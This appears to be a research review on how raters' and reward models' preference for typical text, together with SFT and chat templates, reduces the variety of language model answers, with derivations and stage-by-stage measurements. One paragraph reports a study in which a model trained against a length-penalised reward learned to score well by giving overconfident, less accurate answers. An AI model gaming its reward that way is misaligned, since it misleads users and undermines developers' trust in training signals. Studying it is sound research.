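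Wataoka and colleagues measured how strongly finished judges prefer predictable text, while Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much training adds to that preference, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The only "better" slope in the table that differs reliably from zero is for a base model with no further training, which would fit a preference that comes from pretraining. But even the sign of the slopes is uncertain. Every pair compared stories from two different training stages, and later stages write more predictably, so a judge that favours predictable stories is hard to tell from one that favours later-stage stories. When the researchers controlled for stage, which they did only for longer stories, the slopes for two of OLMo-2's three trained judges changed sign.

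The word "creative" caused a much larger problem than predictability did. Both base models passed the competence check with it, and all five trained judges failed. Most of them tended to answer "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT judge confidently chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual", even when the text made no sense. A developer who used such a model to reward creativity would reward scrambled text, which is the opposite of the error that typicality bias predicts.

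To separate the effect of predictability from that of training stage, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build pairs of equally good stories from one model that differed in predictability. They tested three methods on the final Zephyr model. Asking for a response with a probability under 10% did not make the stories less predictable. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 added 0.77 nats of surprise per token but made the stories less coherent. In a blind reading of four pairs, the higher-temperature stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and the ordinary ones all scored 5. One higher-temperature story described a river on a map and then referred to it as missing from the map. Pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability gave a smaller gap of 0.18 nats, and two of the four less predictable stories they read had broken logic.

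The two researchers therefore never ran the judges on these pairs. They were also the readers, and they preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. Any judge that did the same might only be responding to quality, and the same doubt applies to every correlation between perplexity and ratings in this section.

Two small model families and ten prompts are a narrow basis for general claims. More importantly for reward models, the checkpoints learned to write preferred answers, not to score answers on human comparisons. A reward model fitted directly to biased labels could pick up the bias much more strongly.

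### When raters disagree

Typicality can most affect the choice between two answers when they are about equally good. Open questions produce many such pairs, and raters often disagree about which answer is better.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well model scores match human ratings of answers to open-ended questions. The questions came from Infinity-Chat, the paper's dataset of questions from real chatbot users. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each item, whereas most preference datasets have a few raters per item at best. This produced 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons of pairs. They compared the average human rating with the scores of six reward models and four AI judges, and with perplexity under 56 language models. All three measures tracked human ratings less well when the answers were similar in quality, and also when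 raters disagreed.

Some of that drop would occur even with a good reward model, because keeping only answers with similar human ratings leaves little variation for any score to predict. The result also doesn't show whether the errors are random or favour typical text. But it does show that scores predict human opinion least well on the kind of question where variety matters most. If 13 of 25 people prefer one coffee joke and 12 prefer another, it's sensible to conclude that both are fine. But a reward model will nearly always give one a higher score, and training will then favour it.

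### Correcting the scores

Researchers have several ways to remove an unwanted feature from a reward model, mostly developed for length. The simplest is to estimate how much the score depends on the feature and subtract that amount. For typicality the corrected reward would be

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat{\alpha}\,\bar{\ell}(x,y)$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the answer's typicality, as a per-token average, and $\hat{\alpha}$ is the estimated typicality weight. Subtracting the total instead would pay the model for writing more.

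Subtraction goes wrong at the extremes even when it uses the average log-probability. With a weight of 0.57, a string of random letters whose average is 9 nats below that of a normal answer would gain 5.1 points, so a usable version would need to cap the adjustment.

Correcting for length produced a milder form of overcorrection. Shinoda and colleagues applied an existing regression method to a reward model called FsfairX and tested it on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the hard cases, where the better answer is the plainer one, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy cases, where the better answer is the more elaborate one. Overall accuracy didn't change.

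A second approach changes the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and fell most for vagueness and jargon. It rose for lists and flattery, but the original models had not overvalued these features.

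This method may suit typicality because it only requires rewriting rejected answers in stock phrases, which language models do easily. It doesn't require unusual stories that are also good, which Nik Khah and Bahreini failed to produce. But the reward model could learn to mark down plain, correct sentences along with clichés, since both are typical.

The third approach edits the reward model's internal activations while it scores an answer, without retraining it. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for long answers and for short ones, took the difference as a "length direction", and removed that component from the activations for each new answer. When they used the reward models to choose among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. They consider sensitivity to a model's style, the bias closest to typicality in their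 study, too entangled with content for this kind of fix. Shinoda and colleagues instead replaced the activations of selected neurons, under 2% of the total, with their median values. This avoided most of the losses on easy cases, but its gains on hard ones were small or absent.

No study appears to have used any of these methods against typicality in text. Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several judges and giving each one less weight on text it can easily predict, but they didn't test the idea. The closest attempt concerns images. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* tested scoring models on pairs where a less typical image matched the description and a more typical one contained an error. People chose the correct image in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the subject. PickScore, a model trained on human preferences, did so in only 31% to 34%.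 After training on about 12,000 such pairs, a new scorer reached 91% to 98%. However, its agreement with individual human choices, corrected for chance, was still only about 0.2, so training improved its accuracy on these pairs much more than its agreement with people.

A correction that works on test pairs can still fail in training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the model learned another way to score highly, giving overconfident and less accurate answers to open factual questions. This did not happen without the penalty.

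Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, because a bias that has moved appears only in the answers a model produces after optimising for the corrected score. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough evidence to tell which had happened. A convincing test for typicality bias would therefore train a model on the corrected reward and check whether its answers had become more varied, and whether they had become longer, less coherent or less often correct.

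## How could a slight preference for typical text make a model repeat itself?

Raters in the HelpSteer data picked the more typical of two equally correct answers about 59% of the time when the answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation. That preference is far milder than the repetition of a chatbot that tells the same coffee joke five times in a row. Zhang and colleagues argue that preference tuning amplifies the preference into such repetition because it raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than 1.

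### The derivation

Take a single prompt, and suppose that training can set the probability π(y) of each answer freely, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. The KL-penalised objective of preference tuning is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the usual tool for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

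$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, this rearranges to

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

Each extra point of reward therefore adds 1/β to an answer's log-probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With β at 0.1, one extra point multiplies the answer's odds against another answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Taking exponentials gives the formula behind DPO, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$. Physicists call this form a Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered results that control theorists already had. Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula in another way, which also shows that the optimum is unique. Apart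 from a constant, the objective equals −β times the KL divergence between π and π\*, and that divergence is zero only when the two are identical.

Now put in the reward with typicality bias, using the reference model to measure typicality:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta} + \frac{\alpha}{\beta} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{\epsilon}{\beta}\right)$$

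The noise ε scales every answer equally, so it disappears when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. The exponential of (α/β) log π_ref(y) is just π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, which combines with the π_ref(y) already in front:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The sharpening exponent γ is 1 if raters have no typicality bias and above 1 if they have any. It grows as the bias gets stronger or the KL penalty gets weaker. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves the special case in which the log-probability is the whole reward. In that case α is 1 and the reward has no term for true merit, so the optimum is the reference model's distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β.

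### Breaking ties

The formula is easier to read as the odds between two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(A) - r_{\text{true}}(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

If A is clearly better than B, the exponential term usually determines which is more likely. If they are equally good, that term equals 1, and only the exponent γ can change the odds. Such ties are rare among good answers to a factual question but common among good responses to a request for a joke.

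Suppose a reference model generates four equally good coffee jokes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For γ = 2, we square these to get 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, then divide each result by their sum, 0.30.

| | γ = 1 (no bias) | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Joke B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Joke C | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Joke D | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
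| Chance that five requests all get the same joke | 1% | 5% | 30% |

The γ = 1 column holds however weak the KL penalty is. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that two answers with equal rewards keep exactly the odds they had under the reference model, whatever the value of β. Typicality bias gives equally good answers unequal rewards, so this result no longer applies to them. The paper also argues that the objective can concentrate answers without any rater bias.

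Typicality bias also makes it harder for a good but unusual joke to become as probable as a typical one. GX-Chen and colleagues work out how much extra reward an unlikely answer needs to match a likely one. When the reward includes typicality bias, joke D must beat joke A in true merit by (α + β) log 4 to become as probable. If β is 0.1 and there is no bias, D needs a lead of 0.14 points, and unbiased raters would prefer it only 53% of the time. If γ is 5, so that α is 0.4, D needs a lead of 0.69 points. Unbiased raters would then prefer D two times out of three, but the tuned model would still tell A as often as D.

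### Why this differs from a lower temperature

Zhang and colleagues compare the effect to temperature scaling. The comparison holds if a whole answer is drawn from a list, but chatbots apply temperature to one token at a time, and Tomihari and Sato prove that the two operations generally give different results. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power favours opening words that lead to a few very likely continuations, while lowering the temperature adjusts each token's probabilities without accounting for what could follow.

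For example, suppose 40% of a model's jokes start with "Why" and are all the same joke, while 60% start with "What" and are spread evenly over ten jokes. Lowering the temperature to one half squares the probabilities at each token, so "What" rises to 69%. If typicality bias instead squares the probabilities of whole jokes, the single "Why" joke gets 0.16 and the ten others get 0.0036 each, or 0.036 together, so "What" falls to 18%. Typicality bias therefore raises the probability of a stock joke with one fixed wording more than a low temperature would, and turning the temperature up afterwards doesn't exactly reverse the change.

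### How large is the exponent?

So far the argument shows only that γ is above 1, and a γ of 1.01 would have no noticeable effect.

It's tempting to take the measured α of 0.57, divide by a β of 0.1 and get a γ of 6.7. But that α applies to the per-token average, so for an answer of T tokens one has to divide it by T before using it here. The exponent becomes

$$\gamma_T = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta T}$$

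The table applies this to Zhang and colleagues' estimate for Llama. Its values are calculated from their figures and do not appear in their paper. Rafailov and colleagues use a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising, and GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common in reinforcement learning.

| Answer length | γ at β = 0.5 | γ at β = 0.1 | γ at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 2.1 | 6.7 | 571 |
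| 20 tokens | 1.06 | 1.3 | 29.5 |
| 200 tokens | 1.006 | 1.03 | 3.9 |

At a β of 0.1, the probability of the most likely of four one-token answers would rise from 40% to 87%. If the four answers were each 20 tokens long, roughly the length of a one-line joke, it would rise only to 44%, and at 200 tokens it would stay at 40%. The chance of getting the same 20-token joke five times in a row would rise from about 1% to about 2%. So at this β, the bias that Zhang and colleagues measured is much too weak to explain their coffee example through the tie-break alone.

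In a longer response, a fixed difference in total probability is spread over more tokens, so the typicality gap per token is smaller. Joke A is four times as probable as joke D. If each joke were a single token, the gap would be 1.39 nats per token, and raters with an α of 0.57 would choose A 69% of the time. If each were 20 tokens long, the gap would be 0.07 nats per token, and the same raters would choose A 51% of the time, which leaves very little preference for training to amplify.

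The large exponent for one-token answers is also uncertain. It would explain why the model keeps naming California and Texas, but HelpSteer answers average somewhat over 100 tokens, so applying the α estimated from them to single words is a long extrapolation. If raters respond to the total log-probability instead, the exponent would be about 1.06 at every length, and even one-word answers would lose little variety.

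In an experiment on mathematics and science questions, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, rewarded models for the total log-probability of each answer, aiming at exponents from 1.5 to 4. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. Preference-tuned chatbots have tended to become wordier, which suggests that raters don't strongly reward total log-probability, although a separate liking for long answers could hide such a preference.

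The chat version of the same model, which had already learned how long an answer should be, kept a reasonable length. At an exponent of 4, its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 73.1% to 78.4% with one attempt per problem. The share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts fell as the exponent increased, which is consistent with its attempts becoming more alike. However, an exponent of 1.5 raised that share when the model had many attempts. Mild sharpening may help in mathematics by making wrong answers rarer, but this benefit doesn't apply to four equally good jokes, since none of them is wrong.

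With β at 0.001, the probability of the likeliest of four equally good answers would rise from 40% to 71%, even at 200 tokens. But GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at this β, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes one answer 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as another that started level with it. Almost no two answers would count as tied, and typicality would be just one of many small differences that could determine which answer dominates. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

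### Long answers can still lose whole styles

Long answers may still lose variety even with an exponent of only 1.03. That exponent applies to comparisons between individual texts with similar total probabilities, and at 200 tokens such texts must be almost equally typical per token. A user asking for a story is more likely to notice whether the model varies the kind of plot and opening, and each kind covers a huge number of individual texts.

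Suppose that half of a reference model's bear stories are in a stock style and half are in an unusual one, that the two are equally good, and that they differ by 0.62 nats per token, the standard deviation implied by the HelpSteer regression. Each unusual story is far less probable than a stock one, but there are many more of them, so the two groups can have the same total. If typicality is roughly constant within each group, the bias multiplies the odds between the groups by

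$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, \Delta\bar{\ell}}{\beta}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{0.57 \times 0.62}{0.1}\right) \approx 34$$

where $\Delta\bar{\ell}$ is the gap in average log-probability per token. Length has dropped out of the formula. The even split becomes about 97% stock stories and 3% unusual ones, whether the stories are 200 tokens long or 2,000. At a β of 0.5, it would be 67% and 33%.

Within the stock style, the stories would differ from one another about as much as before. The bear stories in Zhang and colleagues' paper, which shared an opening but weren't copies of each other, fit the theory better than the repeated coffee joke does. But 0.62 is the spread between answers in HelpSteer, and the gap between two styles of story could be much smaller or larger.

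### What the argument assumes

Zhang and colleagues note that merit only has to be approximately equal, but how close it must be depends on the strength of the bias. For the 20-token jokes, with α at 0.57, a lead of only 0.04 points in true merit would cancel joke D's disadvantage from typicality bias. Real jokes surely differ by more than that, so merit would often matter more than typicality between individual jokes. But between styles that differ by 0.62 nats per token, the unusual one would need a lead of 0.35 points to overcome the bias.

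The formula also describes the end point of perfect training, in which every answer's probability can move independently. Real training adjusts shared parameters for a limited number of steps, and it may stop well short of the optimum or change the probabilities of answers that raters never compared. A stronger KL penalty should lower γ and preserve more variety, but in Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment it reduced variety further. Either their models were far from the optimum, or something other than typicality bias caused the loss of variety.

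A further assumption is that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences faithfully. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward preserves the raters' bias, and that collecting more of the same data doesn't remove it. An inaccurate reward model could make γ larger or smaller. In the extreme case, a reward model labels DPO pairs and always ranks the more typical of two equally good answers higher. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so no finite α describes the result, and the gap stops growing only when training ends. Collapse isn't inevitable in practice, since the same paper reports that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the data they are meant to match.

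Finally, the derivation uses one model both to measure typicality and to anchor the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues use a base model for this, but preference tuning normally starts from an SFT model. With separate models, the optimum for equally good answers is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

This is no longer a power of a single distribution, and it doesn't always reduce variety. Suppose the base model tells the four jokes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but SFT has reversed them to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If α/β is 1, the tuned model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which are more even than either set. If α/β is 4, the base model's most likely joke gets 54% and its least likely gets under 1%. Typicality bias favours answers that are likely under the base model, so it harms variety most when SFT has already concentrated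 the model on the same answers. This can easily happen. For example, when no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make a reference model by training on the preferred answers in the preference data, so any typicality bias in those choices affects both the reference model and the preference tuning.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes newer methods that don't keep a fixed reference model. Some drop the KL penalty, and one, ProRL, periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. ProRL was developed for rewards that a program can check, which don't contain rater bias. If a developer replaced the reference model this way while training on a biased preference reward, and each round reached its optimum, every round would add α/β to the exponent γ. With α/β at 1, four rounds would raise γ from 1 to 5 and joke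 A's probability from 40% to 79%.

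## How much of the loss of variety comes from preference data?

Typicality bias acts through preference data, so it can't directly explain variety that a model lost before being trained on that data. Some developers publish a copy of their model after every training stage, which lets researchers check when the variety disappears.

Zhang and colleagues measured variety at each training stage of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 by asking the models to continue poems. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average similarity between answers from 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, the model after SFT 20.8%, and the model after DPO 10.8%. Of the 34.6 points lost, SFT accounts for 24.6 (71%) and DPO 10.0 (29%). The proportional losses are closer, with SFT removing 54% of the initial variety and DPO removing 48% of what remained.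 Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SFT and chat templates also reduce variety, but still give typicality bias a central role.

### Three ways of training one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares three lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models that share a base model. The Think line is the reasoning version described earlier, whose SFT data came from just two other models. The Instruct line answers directly and was trained on data from a broader mix of sources, including three GPT models. The RL-Zero line was trained from the base model with reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

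The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and contested questions. They measured the variety of word sequences, the distance between the answers' embeddings, how often answers contradicted each other, and the effective number of different answers. The table gives the results for embedding distance, as percentages of the base model's score.

| Line | After SFT, relative to base | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety left |
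|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The paper concludes that variety collapses at SFT in Think and at DPO in Instruct. The table shows a larger loss for Instruct at SFT (38 points) than at DPO (23 points) because it measures the SFT loss from the base model. Instruct's SFT actually started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. Training on the broader data raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level, and DPO then removed 23 points. DPO therefore caused the largest loss in Instruct's own training, though much of what it removed was variety that SFT had just restored.

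How much variety a stage removes also depends on how much the earlier stages left. When a model already gives nearly the same answer every time, the preferred and rejected answers are close together, and DPO has little variety to remove. Think's small loss of variety at DPO therefore doesn't show that its preference data were harmless. The same data might have removed much more from a more varied model.

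Human raters didn't directly produce these preference pairs. Think's pairs came from Delta Learning, which labels a stronger model's answer as preferred over a weaker model's, while Instruct's included the GPT-judged pairs mentioned earlier. If typical answers won more often, the cause was the choice of models or how the AI judge scored answers.

RL-Zero's 93% shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy variety, but RL-Zero wasn't rewarded for writing better stories. On story prompts, it kept about as much variety as the base model, and an AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time. Think and Instruct lost 63% of their variety on the same prompts but won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model. We can therefore infer little from RL-Zero about how reinforcement learning on human preferences would affect stories.

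Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured variety again among correct answers only. The share of the drop that remained was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on one of the coding tests. This calculation isn't possible for coffee jokes, which have no correct answer.

### The same comparison in other models

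In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, 20 times per category. Parikh measured variety as entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same and rises as answers spread out. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from each of three stages of Zephyr and grouped answers with similar wording. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after SFT and to 8.01 after DPO.

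The next table converts these results, and those for Tülu 3 70B, into percentages of each base model's score.

| Model and task | Lost at SFT | Lost at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | 54% | 22% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, one-word answers | 58% | 6% |
| Olmo 3 7B, one-word answers | 38% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 8B, one-word answers | 25% | 1% |
| Zephyr 7B, 200 questions | 7% | 7% |

SFT removed at least as much variety as DPO in every row, though the measures differ too much to compare the size of the loss between tasks. Zephyr's loss was the most evenly split between the two stages. The share of questions on which all ten of its answers fell into one group rose from 0% to 1.5% after SFT and to 4.0% after DPO, so complete collapse was rare but arose mostly during DPO.

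*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that the share of the loss from preference data varied with model size. The study measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, while OLMo-2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and preference training (DPO) reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT.

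To see which questions lose variety, Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, drew 50 answers to each of 100 open questions from two sizes each of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. The questions with the most uniform answers after SFT were nearly the same after DPO and after reinforcement learning, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between stages. Preference tuning mostly intensified a pattern already present after SFT. This fits the sharpening formula from the previous section, but almost any mild further narrowing would produce the same result.

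### Preferences from pretraining

All these comparisons need a figure for the base model's diversity, which depends heavily on the prompt. Fortier and colleagues had base models complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama 3.1 8B's completions ranged from rubber bands to worms. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same text, without training the models further, 87% of Llama's completions called time a river and 85% of Olmo 3 7B's called it a thief.

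Convergence was weaker for other topics. The most common metaphor for nostalgia or hope accounted for 16% to 34% of completions, depending on the model. Still, the result suggests that a base model's output is varied partly because the model imitates many kinds of writer, and that a helpful assistant is a less varied writer than most. SFT would then reduce variety just by training the model to imitate that one kind of writer.

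*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar process for random choices. The researchers searched for an opening text that would make a base model answer like a model after SFT. In their account, SFT settles on a distribution that the base model already contains, and later stages sharpen it. They couldn't find such an opening for more open-ended tasks, including metaphors about time. Some resemblance is also likely because they tried many openings and kept the best match.

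Parikh avoided the problem of sampling base models by reading their probabilities directly. For each category, he took about six leading answers from a panel of 105 models and checked which one the base model ranked first. The top-ranked answer was the panel's favourite in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, this figure stayed at 68% after SFT, but the favourite's share of the probability among these answers rose from 0.44 to 0.58. SFT can therefore sharpen a model's existing distribution over answers without using preference pairs, and the effect is much like the one typicality bias is supposed to have.

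Other repeated answers are new. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, wrote 4,442 prompts such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and ran each one 30 times on Olmo 3 7B. They counted a prompt as biased if one answer made up more than 65% of the replies. They then asked the same thing in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if the model mostly kept giving the same answer in these settings, and shallow if it didn't.

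| Stage | Deep | Shallow | Total biased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% | 17.8% |
| After SFT | 10.8% | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

The total after DPO was 46.2%. SFT therefore accounts for 53% of the overall increase, DPO for 31% and reinforcement learning for 16%. Deep biases hardly grew, and they were more likely than shallow ones to have the same top answer as the base model. After SFT, this was true of 62% of the deepest biases and 21% of the shallowest.

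The butterfly was a monarch before and after SFT, but the random number changed from 1 in every base model reply to 42 in 73% of replies after SFT. Vo and colleagues found an SFT example in which a user asks for a random number and gets 42. The favourite random big cat changed from lion to tiger, and they found a matching example for that too. They could trace only a small fraction of biases to SFT examples, but amplification alone can't easily explain a new favourite, either here or in the random numbers that Janus collected.

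Fortier and colleagues argue that SFT amplifies existing preferences but doesn't introduce new ones. They added one metaphor per topic to a set of about 1,000 training examples. If the base model already favoured the metaphor, the tuned model used it in 48% to 92% of answers. The model didn't learn food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example, but it did learn the sandwich metaphor from five to seven copies. The random-number and big-cat results also show that real SFT data can change a model's favourite answer, so their conclusion holds best for a single implausible example.

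### What SFT does without rater bias

SFT has no built-in tendency to reduce variety below that of its training data, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. The study compares collision probabilities, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If $p$ holds the true probabilities, $q$ the model's and $b$ the model's average error over repeated training runs, then

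$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}(q) + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p^\top b$$

where $C$ is the collision probability. The first term on the right is the variation between training runs, and the second is the squared average error. Neither can be negative, so both make the model more repetitive. The third term can have either sign, and if it is negative enough the model ends up more varied than its data.

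For example, suppose people tell two coffee jokes equally often, and a model copies the proportions it sees in ten examples. Its proportions are right on average, but a particular set of ten may contain seven of one joke and three of the other. Two jokes told by people match with probability 0.50, while two from the model match with probability 0.55 on average. With only one example, the model would always repeat that joke. Random imbalances in the training data can therefore reduce variety even when nobody prefers either joke.

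To test this, the researchers trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random settings were too varied on average when they had little data. Over most of the range of data sizes they were too repetitive, and the gap between their variety and the language's shrank as the data grew. A second set of models, which had first learned to favour common tokens, also tended to be too repetitive. Even for these models, the term that reflects the starting preference contributed at most 31% of the gap.

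The researchers also trained four chat models on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models had collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of people. After about 3,000 examples, all four were typically within 10% of the human level on every survey. SFT on varied human answers can therefore restore variety, as Instruct's broader data did.

This makes the narrow source of Think's SFT data the most likely reason for its collapse, although Think and Instruct differ in more than the number of data sources. GPT-4, which supplied some of Instruct's SFT examples, had already been tuned on human preferences. If typicality bias had narrowed GPT-4's answers, a model trained on them would inherit the effect during SFT, before seeing any preference pairs of its own. Some of the diversity loss measured at the SFT stage may therefore come indirectly from rater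 bias.

SFT does not always reproduce the proportions in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey answers from two groups, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated whichever side had the majority. The effect was strong both after SFT alone and when training ended with DPO. The researchers set the proportions themselves, so no rater's preference for typical text was involved. Differences in the amount of training might explain why the survey models in the other study matched people so closely, but no direct comparison has tested this.

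### Chat templates

Chatbots wrap every request in a template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five tuned models on the same requests with and without the template. Variety was higher without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. One of the models, Tülu 3 8B after SFT only, had never trained on preference pairs, but the average distance between embeddings of its short story completions still rose from 0.39 to 0.56 when the template was removed.

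Removing special markers but keeping plain labels for the two speakers recovered only part of the variety. The labels may be enough to make the model act as an assistant, much as a cheerful opening did for the base models. In a separate model that Yun and colleagues trained, removing the template also lowered accuracy on an instruction-following test from 31% to 16%, so some of the extra variety may have come from answers that ignored the request.

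They therefore trained another copy of that model on the same data without any template. This copy followed instructions as well as the ordinary version, and a reward model scored its answers higher. On one set of story prompts, it kept 80% of the variety that the ordinary model gained when the template was dropped, but on another set it kept only 31%. The template seems to cause some of the loss by itself, but how much depends on the task.

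### The share left for typicality bias

Among the models with figures for both SFT and DPO, DPO's share of the variety lost by the end of DPO ranges from about 5% in Tülu 3 8B to about half in Zephyr and more in OLMo-2 13B. Typicality bias can explain only part of this share, because DPO also removes bad answers and the training objective can concentrate a model's answers even when raters have no bias, as a later section explains. Any bias inherited from other models during SFT would add to typicality bias's total contribution. The evidence is consistent with typicality bias being a partial cause of the loss, probably a minor one when SFT has already made the answers uniform and possibly a major one when SFT has left them varied.

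No study appears to have directly measured how much of the loss comes from preference data. One way would be to tune the same SFT model on preference data with and without the bias. In UltraFeedback, the preferred answer is the more typical one in about 59% of pairs. From 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, researchers could drop 1,800 of the roughly 5,900 in which the more typical answer was preferred, leaving about 4,100 pairs of each kind. For comparison, they could drop 1,800 of the 10,000 pairs at random, which would keep the bias and make both sets the same size. The gaps in quality, length and typicality between paired answers would also need to be similar in both sets, or balancing might remove good judgements along with the bias.

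The share of DPO's loss due to typicality would then be

$$\frac{D_{\text{balanced}} - D_{\text{ordinary}}}{D_{\text{SFT}} - D_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

where each $D$ is the output diversity of the model named. Suppose Tülu 3 70B fell from 20.8% to 13.8% with balanced pairs, instead of to 10.8%. The imbalance would explain 3.0 of the 10.0 points lost at DPO, or 30%, but only 9% of the total loss since the base model.

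A stronger version of the experiment would copy Liu and colleagues' design and vary the share of pairs won by the more typical answer in steps, for example from 30% to 70%. If variety fell steadily as the share rose, chance differences between two training runs would be an unlikely explanation. The experiment should begin with an SFT model that still gives varied answers, because Liu and colleagues found that DPO on a balanced set barely changed a model that already leaned towards one group. Balanced pairs may therefore prevent further loss without restoring what SFT removed. Repeating the experiment with one SFT model trained on human-written answers and another trained on a chatbot's answers would help show how much bias a model inherits from the chatbot.

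## How is the variety of one model's answers measured?

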